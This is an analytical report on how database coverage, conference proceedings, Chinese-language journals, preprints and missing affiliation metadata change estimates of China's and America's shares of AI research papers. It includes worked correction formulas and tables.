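Conference papers made up 36% of China's output that year and 10% of America's. A journal-only search therefore kept 64% of the Chinese papers and 90% of the American ones, so China's coverage relative to America's was 0.71. In computer science, China led when the researchers included conference proceedings, but the United States led when they excluded them. The same reversal occurred in electrical engineering and mechanical engineering. A comparison of AI papers alone would be better evidence, but computer science is the closest field they tested.

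China's conference output had grown more than elevenfold since 2000, while its journal output had grown about fourfold. Michels and Fu suggest that conferences held in China may explain some of this, since they are cheaper and easier for young researchers to attend. Established conferences had also gained Asian counterparts. For instance, the International Semantic Web Conference began in 2002, and an Asian version met in Beijing in 2006.

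Many of these conferences had little influence. On an index from −100 to 100, where 0 is the world average, the conferences where Chinese researchers published in 2007 scored −39 for the citations their papers typically received, compared with 65 for those where Americans published.

Indonesia shows how far local conferences can change a national total. Conference papers rose from 23% of the country's Web of Science output in 2011 to 80% in 2018. To check whether the database had simply added more conferences, Purnell looked at the six series with the most Indonesian papers. Only two had been added to the index since 2014, so most of the growth was real. In one earth-science series, Indonesian papers went from 6 in 2014 to 2,821 in 2018, and the share of its conferences held in Indonesia rose from 17% to 48%. In Dimensions, conference papers stayed below a fifth of Indonesian output over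 the same period, so an analyst using only Dimensions would have missed the shift.

So around 2010, omitting all proceedings made China look weaker in a count of total output. Omitting the leading AI conferences had the opposite effect, but in computer science this effect was smaller, because those conferences were a small part of all conferences.

### National shares since 2024

China has since caught up at the leading conferences too. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's.

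At ICLR in April 2026, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on posters and American ones for about 30%, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). For oral presentations, which the organisers award to only 4% of papers, American institutions accounted for about 40% and Chinese ones for about 30%.

NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal, describes the most detailed recent count, by the Magellan Technology Research Institute. Of the 6,341 papers that ICML accepted in 2026, 2,446 had a first author in China, 46% more than the 1,675 with a first author in the United States. It was the first ICML at which China led. The United States had more of the 536 papers that the organisers picked as spotlights, with 172 to China's 154.

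Counting papers by first author makes China's lead look somewhat larger. The institute also reports that 84.4% of the papers with a Chinese author had a Chinese first author, while for American papers the figure was 69.3%. Dividing the first-author totals by these percentages gives about 2,900 papers with any author in China and 2,420 with any author in the United States, a Chinese lead of 20%.

| Source | Papers | Basis | China ÷ US |
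|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 13 top conferences, 2019 | Papers | 0.6 |
| AI World | ICLR 2026, posters | Author affiliations | 1.3 |
| AI World | ICLR 2026, orals | Author affiliations | 0.75 |
| 网易 | ICML 2026, all papers | First authors | 1.5 |
| 网易 | ICML 2026, all papers | Any author (estimate) | 1.2 |
| 网易 | ICML 2026, spotlights | First authors | 0.9 |

The comparison also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted with mainland China. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that the United States had about 32% of the papers at a global AI conference and Hong Kong had 7.7%. Social media users pointed out that mainland China and Hong Kong together would exceed half. That would put the mainland's share above 42%, or at least 1.3 times the US share, and the combined share at no less than about 1.6 times the US share. The combined figure may be too high, though, if papers with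 authors in both places were counted once for each.

Analysts count different numbers of papers for the same conference. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* counts 4,036 papers for NeurIPS 2024, but Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports that a WIRED analysis used 4,497. The counts probably differ because NeurIPS runs several tracks. In 2025 it had a main programme, a track for datasets and benchmarks, and one for position papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Different analysts' national shares are comparable only if they cover the same tracks.

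Chinese researchers can be even more dominant outside the most prestigious conferences. In 2026, they submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI, an older general AI conference, making up over 60% of all submissions. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that reviewers accepted 541 of them, or 13.3%. This rate was below the conference average, so China's share of accepted papers must have been smaller than its share of submissions.

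These figures change part of the older argument about journal-only counts, but leaving out the leading conferences still makes China's lead over the United States look larger. China's share at these conferences is now at least as high as in the field overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at 35.91% of all AI publications in 2025, and China had 39% of the first authors at ICML. But the United States also has a much larger share at these conferences than elsewhere. In Poleg's data, China publishes about twice as many AI articles as the United States, and the ratios in the table above are all far lower.

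A missing NeurIPS volume can ruin a comparison of leading research, but it has very little effect on a comparison of total output. NeurIPS and ICLR together had about 6,300 papers in 2024 by the lower count, which is a tenth of the conference papers in the AI Index and 2.4% of all its AI publications. Suppose China has 36% of all AI publications and the United States 18%, and that China has 40% of the papers at these two conferences and the United States 30%. Removing those papers would raise the ratio of Chinese to American publications from 2.00 to 2.03. Removing five times as many papers with the same split would raise it to about 2.2.

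The effect of the remaining conferences on today's ratio is harder to determine. In 2009 China's position was far stronger in proceedings than in journals, but its journal output has grown enormously since. Leaving out the lesser conferences would exaggerate China's lead if that lead is now larger in journals, and understate it if the lead is larger at the conferences. Anyone with a Web of Science subscription could find out which by running the same AI search with and without the proceedings index.

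### The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

National shares at a conference also depend on who is willing and able to submit. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a US Treasury search tool for sanctioned organisations, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. Researchers took this to mean that anyone at a listed institution could no longer submit or review papers. The long list included the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference*. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also names the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

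The reaction in China was quick. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned and that the CCF urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would leave NeurIPS papers out of its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). On 27 March the organisers apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers.

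It is too early to know whether this reduced China's share, because NeurIPS 2026 takes place this December and the first national breakdowns will follow. Authors who avoid NeurIPS can send the same papers to ICML or ICLR, so China's share could fall at one conference and rise at another without any change in its research. The quarrel could also change a database's total for China if authors choose a venue that the database doesn't cover.

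Submissions to IJCAI suggest that official disapproval has a limited effect. The CCF moved the conference from the top category of its list to the second, and these categories matter for promotions at Chinese universities, but Chinese researchers still supplied most of the submissions. 雷峰网 concludes that people had overestimated the list's influence. However, a lower ranking is a milder signal than a call for a boycott, and the article does not give the number of Chinese submissions for the previous year.

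### Preprints that count twice, or not at all

Adding arXiv to a count captures work that conferences and journals have not yet published, but risks counting the same research several times, because one project can produce a preprint, a conference paper and an extended journal article.

Michels and Fu looked for conference papers that later became journal articles with the same title and at least one of the same authors. They found matches for only about 1.5% of the conference papers from the early 2000s. This figure is surely too low, because authors change titles. Earlier studies they cite found that at least 22% of journal articles had a conference predecessor, and that extended conference papers made up between 3.8% and 58.1% of the articles in five software-engineering journals. Whether such a pair counts as one piece of research is partly a matter of judgement. In a survey of authors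 who had republished conference papers as journal articles, about 60% of the articles had a considerably or completely changed main text.

Conferences now deliberately include some journal papers in their programmes. NeurIPS (2026) has a track for papers that journals have already accepted. It contains 88 papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Databases record these as journal articles, so an analyst who adds the conference's own list to a journal count will count them twice.

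Double counting distorts a national comparison only if it is more common for one country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and the United States each publish 1,000 papers, and that 50% of the Chinese papers and 80% of the American ones first appear on arXiv. If a database fails to match half of these preprints to their published versions, it will count those papers twice and show 1,250 Chinese papers and 1,400 American ones. China will appear to publish 11% fewer papers solely because fewer of its papers were posted as preprints.

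Careful matching, of the kind CSET does for its Merged Academic Corpus, reduces the problem. Ordinary counts in Scopus and the Web of Science Core Collection avoid it by excluding preprints, but this makes them several months to a year out of date and omits papers whose authors never intended to publish them elsewhere.

CSET included arXiv in its comparison because private laboratories often use it to report their latest innovations. Leaving arXiv out probably undercounts the United States more than China. Stanford HAI found that companies contributed about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024 and 18% of Chinese ones, excluding papers with no recorded affiliation. This is only indirect evidence, since the figures do not separate reports that stayed on arXiv from papers that companies also sent to conferences.

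### Research that leaves no paper

Companies now disclose less about the systems that matter most to them. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, and universities alone produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their largest models.

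Some of these companies hardly appear in a count of conference papers, though a company like this can be near the front of the field. Companies working without a university wrote 3.2% of the papers at ICML 2026, and companies and universities together wrote another 31.2%. Google had the most papers of any company, with 93, and Anthropic had the fewest of the companies that the Magellan institute ranked. Yet Anthropic was fourth in the world for notable models in 2025, with seven.

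Paper counts understate American research if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and there is reason to think they do. The United States had 50 notable models in 2025 and China had 30, and the three companies that Stanford HAI singles out for withholding details are all American. The analysts also say they cannot fully substantiate recent comparisons of computing power between the two countries, because the developers of American models have not reported it. However, Chinese companies also keep some of their work secret, and none of this evidence measures how many papers the companies would have written if they had been more open.

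Still, unpublished company research seems unlikely to change the ranking. At ICML, the United States had 771 fewer first-author papers than China. Companies from all countries, working alone, published about 200 papers there. To close the gap at this one conference, American companies would have to be withholding nearly four times that number, all good enough for ICML. The gap in the field as a whole is far bigger.

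Unpublished work therefore does little to weaken the claim that China produces more AI papers, but it is a good reason not to treat papers as a measure of national strength.

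## Research published in Chinese

Chinese-language journals are much harder to add to a database than a missing conference, which requires only the proceedings. China has 5,211 scientific journals belonging to 3,217 institutions, according to figures from the China Association for Science and Technology cited by Zhang and colleagues. More than three quarters of those institutions own just one journal, so the owner of a foreign database has few large publishers to deal with.

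In 2023, Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences carried about 997,300 citable articles, 1.37 times the roughly 728,700 that Chinese researchers published in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, the best-known international index. If few articles appear in both counts, an analyst who uses only the index sees about 42% of China's journal output in science.

### AI papers in Chinese

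The ratio could be quite different in AI, where the evidence is patchy and mostly old. For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), the RAND Corporation researchers Ish, Lohn and Curriden searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 papers with an author in China. They found 10,733 results for the equivalent Chinese term in CNKI. They took this to mean that the two literatures were roughly equal in size, although the CNKI figure is about two and a half times the Scopus figure. CNKI also holds theses, so the numbers of comparable papers may have been closer than these results suggest.

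CSET made a better comparison by counting the AI papers of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven engineering universities with close ties to China's armed forces. In 2018 these universities had 3,781 AI papers in CNKI and 3,802 in the rest of CSET's corpus. That was the first year since at least 2010 in which CNKI had fewer.

Even the most prestigious universities publish AI research in Chinese. Tsinghua had more than 1,600 AI papers in CNKI in 2020, by the same CSET count. ETO lists 14,290 English-language AI articles from Tsinghua for 2019 to 2024, or about 2,400 a year. These figures suggest roughly two papers in Chinese for every three in English. The true ratio is probably lower, because ETO's method is stricter than CSET's. CSET counted any paper with an AI keyword in its title, abstract or full text.

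### What OpenAlex has of this literature

AI papers fall under several disciplines in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of OpenAlex with Wanfang, but the most relevant is industrial technology, which includes computing in the Chinese library classification. OpenAlex has 152 of the 446 core journals in that group, or 34%, compared with 37% for all disciplines. Wanfang lists 1,458,769 articles from those 152 journals, and OpenAlex has 399,563 of them, or 27%, compared with 24% for all disciplines. If the missing journals are of similar size, OpenAlex has about 9% of the core literature in industrial technology, about the same share as across all disciplines.

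Coverage of recent years is below these averages. It was highest around 2010 and has been notably lower since 2015, when most AI papers appeared. An article in OpenAlex may still not count for China, because OpenAlex links only 44% of the Chinese-language articles to an institution.

Part of the difficulty is with article identifiers, or DOIs. Two Chinese agencies register DOIs for Chinese-language journals. By April 2025, the larger one, which Wanfang runs with a state institute, had registered 36.3 million for journal articles, and the other, CNKI, had registered 19.1 million. Neither offers open bulk access as Crossref does, and both ask journals for much less information about each article. Many journals also assign a DOI at publication but activate it only later. Wanfang's records include a DOI for 72% of the articles that the researchers could match between Wanfang and OpenAlex, while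 OpenAlex has a DOI for only 27% of its Chinese-language articles.

### The false rise and fall

OpenAlex once had far more research published in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues found that CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011. The proportion fell to 34.7% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. This change in coverage produced the false rise and fall in China's recorded output.

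The researchers first checked whether OpenAlex had mistaken foreign institutions for Chinese ones. They found 301 institutions that OpenAlex listed as Chinese with papers in 2011 but none in 2016. They looked up the 50 largest, and all were in China. They then compared journals and found that 4,506 with Chinese papers in 2011 had disappeared from OpenAlex by 2016. Of the papers in those journals, 92% had come from CNKI.

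Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that OpenAlex had about 548,000 Chinese papers for 2011 and 361,000 for 2016, a drop of a third. Without the CNKI records, the total rose from between 165,000 and 220,000 in 2011 to about 356,000 in 2016. An analyst who included those records would therefore have reported a decline when the number of papers was growing rapidly.

Restricting the search to English does not solve the problem. When the researchers read the full texts of samples of CNKI papers that OpenAlex labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese. OpenAlex had judged the language from titles and abstracts, which Chinese journals often provide in English. It has since improved its method, which should make new counts more accurate but could also create another break in the data, because papers previously mislabelled as English may now drop out of an English-only count.

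The same error can affect trends in AI research. Stanford HAI's count of English-language AI publications uses OpenAlex and goes back to 2013, when CNKI was still a major source of Chinese papers. Unless the analysts removed those papers, China's 2013 figure is too high and its growth since then looks too slow. Hung's comparison also uses OpenAlex and covers 2000 to 2025. Its 2025 figures should be free of this error, but those from around 2011 probably make China look too strong relative to its position a few years later.

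Zheng and colleagues recommend removing papers whose web address in OpenAlex contains ".cnki." and checking the result against established databases. This makes the years comparable but leaves out even more research in Chinese. Keeping the records would not give a fair picture either. The researchers compared OpenAlex's CNKI records for Tsinghua and Peking University with CNKI itself, and found that OpenAlex had only a small proportion of the articles, and that this proportion varied from year to year.

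From 2016 onward, OpenAlex, Scopus and the Web of Science give almost identical totals for China's English-language output. This supports comparisons of recent totals across all fields, though the three databases could still contain different papers. It gives less support to comparisons of AI research, where the databases differ more in their coverage of conferences. All three also leave out most Chinese-language journals, so their agreement doesn't show how much research is missing from all of them.

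### CSET's corpus with and without CNKI

CSET did more than most Western analysts to include research in Chinese. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) combined English-language articles from the Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. By July 2022, CSET had added CNKI, arXiv and Papers with Code, a site that links machine-learning papers to their code. *Counting AI Research* compared results with and without CNKI and found that China's lead in AI research output "is greater than many English-language sources suggest", according to CSET's summary.

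Another CSET study can be used to estimate how much greater. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) used four methods to search for AI papers from 2010 onward in the corpus when it still included CNKI. Depending on the method, 35% to 44% of the papers had an author in China and 13% or 14% had one in the United States. The study also counted how many papers had a title or abstract in Chinese.

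Of every 100 AI papers found by keyword search, 44 had an author in China and 26 had some Chinese text. If all 26 were among the 44, removing them would leave 74 papers, of which 18, or 24%, had an author in China. The table applies the same calculation to each search method and assumes that no American paper had Chinese text.

| How the team found AI papers | China's share | Papers with Chinese text | China's share without them | China ÷ US with them | China ÷ US without them |
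|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in English and Chinese | 44% | 26% | 24% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Similarity to descriptions of each field | 41% | 21% | 25% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Model trained on arXiv papers | 38% | 19% | 23% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Clusters of papers linked by citations | 35% | 16% | 23% | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Removing the papers with Chinese text roughly halves China's lead over the United States, but China stays ahead with every method.

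The estimates without those papers are probably too low for China. Some papers with Chinese text have no recorded country, so removing them does not lower China's total, and some are also in English-language databases. There is also an error in the other direction, because the team kept only papers that cite, or are cited by, at least one other paper in the corpus. This rule probably excluded many CNKI papers, since Chinese-language records often lack reference lists.

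### Why the corpus changed

ETO's *Documentation* no longer lists CNKI, the Web of Science or Dimensions among the sources of the Merged Academic Corpus. The change log lists unnamed new data sources in November 2023 and August 2025. CNKI was still in the corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues described in July 2023, so CSET probably dropped it in one of those months.

The corpus no longer includes the Chinese material because CSET lost access to it. ETO doesn't say why the corpus also lost the Web of Science, but that loss matters much less. Murdick and colleagues found that Microsoft Academic Graph had 88% of the AI articles in the Web of Science, and the corpus now has Microsoft's records through OpenAlex. So at most about one in eight of the AI articles in the Web of Science should be missing from the corpus, and other sources may well supply some of them.

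The loss of CNKI shows in the languages of the corpus. In 2023, 21% of the papers that Schoeberl and colleagues examined, in all fields, had a title or abstract in Chinese. Only 3% of abstracts in the present corpus are in Chinese, which is still the most common language after English. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the present corpus includes older papers and papers without citation links, but this alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

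Readers who got the data from elsewhere learned of the change late. On 17 April 2026, Our World in Data still described the series as covering publications in English and Chinese. It changed the description in an update on 27 April, according to its archived page from the end of that month. For months, and perhaps for more than two years, people could have used the series believing it included Chinese-language journals when it had hardly any.

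The new description instead emphasizes that CSET's AI classifier works only on English titles and abstracts. This probably excludes little Chinese-language research. When Schoeberl and colleagues searched for keywords in English and Chinese, 96% of the AI papers they found had an English title or abstract. Even if the remaining 4% were all Chinese, leaving them out would lower China's share only from 44% to about 42%. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the team used 104 English search terms but only 35 Chinese ones, and never tested how well the Chinese ones worked.

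CSET is missing most Chinese-language AI papers because it no longer has a source for them. Restoring its access to CNKI would bring back most of them even with the present classifier, but adding a classifier for Chinese text alone would not.

### How far the missing papers could move China's share

Without CNKI, an analyst can still ask how much the missing papers would have to matter. Let s be China's share of the AI papers in a database, and let k be the number of missing Chinese-language papers for each Chinese paper that the database has. For every paper in the database, s are Chinese and s × k are missing. Adding the missing ones increases China's total to s + sk and the world total to 1 + sk, so

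corrected share = s(1 + k) / (1 + sk)

The table applies the formula to two starting shares. The lower, 29%, is an assumption. The higher, 36%, is close to China's share of AI publications in 2025 according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications*.

| Missing papers per indexed Chinese paper (k) | Corrected share if s = 29% | Corrected share if s = 36% |
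|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 53% |
| 1.37 | 49% | 57% |

China would have more than half of the world's AI papers if k exceeded 1.45 in the first case or 0.78 in the second.

The last row uses the ratio for all the natural sciences. It illustrates how large the effect could get, but it is not a good estimate for AI, partly because the 997,300 articles include medicine and agriculture, which have very large domestic literatures. The 728,700 are also only journal articles, whereas about half of AI publications appear elsewhere. If a database held as many AI conference papers and preprints by Chinese researchers as journal articles, k would fall from 1.37 to about 0.7 for that reason alone, and a share of 29% would be adjusted to 41%. Some of the Chinese-language articles are also in OpenAlex already, so they are not missing.

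However, the figures specific to AI are not much lower. If all the papers with Chinese text in Schoeberl and colleagues' study had an author in China, there were between 0.8 and 1.4 of them for every other Chinese AI paper, depending on the search method. The ratio was 1.0 for the Seven Sons in 2018 and perhaps 0.7 for Tsinghua around 2020. All these ratios probably overstate the number of missing papers, because some of the papers are also in other databases and Chinese researchers now publish more in English than they did then. A ratio of about 0.5 seems more plausible for current papers than 1.37, but this is a guess, and only a new comparison with CNKI or Wanfang could settle it.

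The formula also counts missing papers only for China, although Japanese, Korean and Russian researchers publish in their own languages too. If one paper is missing for every ten indexed from the rest of the world, China's corrected share falls from 38% to 36%, with s at 29% and k at 0.5.

The correction is simpler for a comparison with the United States alone. American researchers publish almost nothing in languages that the databases neglect, so the ratio of Chinese to American papers increases by a factor of 1 + k. This is the relative-coverage formula with China's coverage divided by 1 + k. If k is 0.5, a Chinese lead of 2 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.

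Counting the missing Chinese-language papers would raise China's total, so it could overturn an American lead but not a Chinese one. In Draux's totals for the decade or so to 2023, which have problems of their own, the United States had 1.66 times as many AI papers as China. China would draw level if Dimensions lacked 0.66 Chinese-language papers for each Chinese paper it had (k = 0.66), which is well within the range of the evidence. Claims that the United States leads in total AI papers are therefore unreliable if they come from a database without Chinese-language journals. Claims about NeurIPS or ICML are unaffected, because papers there are all in English.

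### Whether the missing papers are comparable

All these calculations give an article in a Chinese university's journal the same weight as any other paper. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the count.

The missing research includes most of the published AI research by people affiliated with China's security forces, 93% of which was in Chinese, according to CSET. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published a growing amount of AI research from 2010 to 2020, mostly in Chinese-language journals. CSET also found a small number of AI papers in CNKI, and none elsewhere, from the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, two parts of the People's Liberation Army that analysts consider important for its use of AI.

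These papers are too few to change a national total by much. But anyone using an English-language database to study military or police uses of AI in China will see very little of what the organisations themselves publish. Restoring CNKI would help that analyst far more than someone comparing national totals. Even CNKI contains only what authors were free to publish, and some military researchers may write under other affiliations.

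The evidence on quality is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested journals from a selective list, and fewer than a quarter of the academic journals in CNKI belong to its core tier. An analyst who wants to count only core journals should use a lower k. For example, someone who expects half of the missing articles to meet Scopus's standards can halve k.

Citation figures from CSET give indirect evidence about Chinese-language papers. From 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were among the most-cited tenth of all papers, compared with 10% of its other papers. Those other papers were therefore about average, since a tenth of all papers are in the top tenth by definition. They presumably included most papers from CNKI, which was part of CSET's corpus at the time, but they also included a great many papers in English, which may have done better than the Chinese-language ones.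 The figures also cover all fields, not just AI, and exclude papers with no citation links.

Some of the missing papers may report research that is already counted, because a team can publish one version in Chinese and another in English. ETO warns that matching duplicates is less reliable when titles and abstracts are in different languages. If a fifth of the missing papers were versions of indexed ones, a k of 0.5 would fall to 0.4. For an uncorrected share of 29%, the corrected share would then fall from 38% to 36%.

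### What Chinese researchers gain by publishing at home

China's rules on promotion and funding have given researchers conflicting incentives about where to publish. Shu and colleagues described how, for decades, papers in the Web of Science earned the strongest rewards, especially at elite universities. The state also encouraged conference papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI told Tech Monitor that China's large output of AI conference papers reflected the government's concerted efforts to advance the field. By the end of 2021, China had published almost a third of the world's AI conference papers, compared with 17% for the United States.

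Articles in Chinese journals have also counted. Chinese institutions use seven prominent lists of journals to evaluate research. The Peking University list in Zhang and colleagues' study dates from 1992 and is one of the oldest. At a university that counts domestic articles, a paper in a core journal helps its author's career whether or not any foreign database includes it.

In February 2020 the government encouraged researchers to publish more of their work in China. The education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding staff directly for papers in the Science Citation Index. The science ministry also wanted assessors to judge researchers on a small number of representative papers, at least a third of which should in principle come from journals published in China. These journals can be in English, and many of the newer ones are. The rule may therefore have moved some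 papers from foreign journals to English-language journals in China, and Scopus or the Web of Science may still include those papers.

It is unclear how far the policy has changed where AI researchers publish. Evidence from before 2020 suggests a shift towards English, at least at the universities CSET examined. The share of the Seven Sons' AI papers published outside CNKI had just passed half. The universities run by the armed forces had been publishing more in English since 2017, although they still published more in Chinese than in English. AI papers from these institutions increased in both languages after China's national AI plan of 2017.

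A return to Chinese-language journals could look like a decline in research. Suppose China produces 1,000 AI papers a year, 700 in English and 300 in Chinese. If authors then move 100 papers from English-language journals to Chinese ones, a database that holds only the English papers will show a 14% drop, from 700 to 600, although China's total output is unchanged. The China Association for Science and Technology's decision to leave NeurIPS papers out of its evaluations could similarly lower conference counts if it leads authors to publish in China instead.

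## Labels, missing countries and counting rules

Estimates of China's share of AI papers can differ widely even when they come from the same database. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the share at 23.2% for 2023, and the next edition put it at 17.8% for 2024. Both editions used OpenAlex, so a reader comparing the two figures would think that China had lost almost a quarter of its share in a year.

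The main change between 2023 and 2024 was in the share of papers without a country, which rose from 20.7% to 39.3%. Stanford HAI includes these papers in the total when it calculates each country's percentage. Dividing China's percentage by the percentage of papers whose country is known leaves them out, and gives China 29.2% in both years (23.20 ÷ 79.35 in 2023 and 17.76 ÷ 60.75 in 2024).

| Area | 2023, all papers | 2024, all papers | 2023, known country | 2024, known country |
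|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

In the uncorrected columns, every region's share falls and only the "unknown" share rises. Multiplying the shares by Stanford HAI's totals gives about 56,300 Chinese papers for 2023 and 45,800 for 2024, a drop of 19%. American papers drop by 16%, while papers of unknown country double from 50,000 to 101,000. It is very unlikely that researchers everywhere published less in a year when the total grew by 6%. The ratio of Chinese to American papers barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4.

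Stanford HAI thinks the jump in papers with an unknown country probably reflects changes in metadata. It also writes that the US share fell by 3 percentage points, but the charts in the two editions show a fall of 1.9. Stanford HAI may have revised the 2023 figure, or it may have compared the US share for 2024 with the North American share for 2023, which was 3 points higher, at 10.3%.

Stanford HAI uses full counting, yet its percentages add up to exactly 100%, so it seems to have made the unusual choice of dividing by country credits instead of papers. China's share of papers would be somewhat higher.

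### Why OpenAlex loses countries

OpenAlex may receive no affiliation text for a paper, or it may fail to match the text to an institution. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains that OpenAlex stores one country for the affiliation text and another for the matched institution, and that the affiliation country is available for more papers. The paper found a country for 56% of the 239 million papers in the November 2024 version of the database. Older papers are more likely to lack a country. According to *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), 64% of works from 2000 and 61% of those from 2005 had none. The share of 2023 AI papers with a known country, about 80%, is therefore high for OpenAlex.

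The recent losses come largely from a few publishers. Jahn checked 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers, published between 2018 and 2025. In its September 2025 version, OpenAlex listed an institution for 95% of the articles from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025. In the rebuilt version released that November, the figures were 84% and 54%. For Elsevier's articles from 2025, the figure was 6.3%. Authors' names did not disappear in the same way.

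Jahn suspects two causes for the missing affiliations. Elsevier and Springer Nature, unlike Wiley, do not pass affiliations to Crossref, one of OpenAlex's sources. But the new version of OpenAlex also lost affiliations for older Elsevier articles, which suggests a technical fault at OpenAlex. When Jahn looked up 500 of the affected articles in December 2025, about a quarter had regained their affiliations, so a later download could give different national shares for the same year.

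This problem affects AI more than it might seem to. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) lists 19 leading specialist AI journals. Elsevier and Springer publish nine of them, including *Machine Learning*, *Neurocomputing* and *Artificial Intelligence*.

Some of the recorded countries may also be wrong. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAlex can infer an affiliation from the author's most recent publications. If an author has just moved from California to Beijing, OpenAlex could credit their paper to the wrong country.

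### Are Chinese papers missing more often?

The 29.2% figure is right only if China has the same share of the papers with no recorded country as of the papers with one. As a group, the papers with no recorded country clearly differ from the rest. In 2023 they made up about a fifth of AI publications but received only 7.5% of the citations. Across all fields, OpenAlex had a country for 95% of the papers on the shortest citation paths from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent, compared with 56% for the whole database. Papers that later work builds on tend to have more complete records, but this doesn't show whether China loses a larger share of its papers than other countries do.

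Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAlex from October 2022, which found that more than 60% of articles lacked complete institutional data and that Chinese institutions were notably underrepresented as a result. OpenAlex links only 44% of articles in Chinese-language journals to an institution, although Zhang and colleagues found affiliation text for 68%. OpenAlex therefore failed to match about a third of the articles for which it had the text. The AI Index covers only publications in English, so this weakness should affect it much less.

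In the most relevant test, however, country data through 2025 were about as complete for authors with Chinese names as for other authors, or more complete. In 2026 they were less complete, at 62.8% against 77.2%. The test comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (Dunivin, 2026), which collected 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used large language models in their research, and took the affiliations from OpenAlex. Dunivin could compare the two groups because records with missing affiliations still include names. A Chinese name is an imperfect guide to country, since many of these authors work in the United States or Europe, but the papers are recent and closely related to AI research.

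There is good evidence that OpenAlex has undercounted Chinese institutions in general, but little evidence that this happened to English-language AI papers in 2024. A gap as large as the one in 2026 would have a moderate effect. If OpenAlex recorded a country for Chinese papers 0.81 times as often as for other papers, a Chinese share of 29.2% among papers with a known country would correspond to a true share of 33.7%.

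China's share of all AI papers in 2024 could be anywhere from 17.76% to 57.01%, depending on how many of the papers with no known country are Chinese. If p is the proportion of those papers that are Chinese, China's share is 17.76% + 39.25% × p.

| Unknown papers that are Chinese (p) | China's share of all AI papers, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 25.6% |
| 29.2% (same as known papers) | 29.2% |
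| 40% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 37.4% |
| 100% | 57.0% |

Both ends of the range are unrealistic, but the data alone can rule out only values outside it. For 2023 the same calculation gives 23.2% to 43.9%, so the range nearly doubled in width in one year.

Missing country data casts less doubt on China's lead over the United States than on the size of China's share. China led by 10.5 percentage points in 2024. Even if none of the papers with no known country were Chinese, the United States would need 27% of them to match China, more than twice its 12% share of the known papers. If China had 29% of the unknown papers, the United States would need 56%. It is hard to think of a metadata fault that would leave out the country for so many American papers but not for Chinese ones.

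### Hung's figure of 36%

Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* also uses OpenAlex data, but puts China's share of AI publications at 35.9% in 2025, about twice the AI Index's figure for 2024. The paper uses data already compiled by OECD.AI, the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

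According to OECD.AI's *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a paper counts as AI if OpenAlex has tagged it with a topic under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing count only if they also fall under one of those two headings, a rule OECD.AI considers conservative. OECD.AI then uses fractional counting by author. Hung points out that this does not settle how to count an author with posts in both China and the United States, so the result depends on how OpenAlex treats the record.

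Information on authors' institutions is available for only about 51% of these AI papers. Hung's national shares add up to 100%, so they must leave out the other 49%. If the 51% also held for 2025, China's 35.9% of the known papers would be 18.3% of all of them, almost exactly what the AI Index gives for 2024. Most of the difference between the two headline figures comes from the different totals the analysts divided by.

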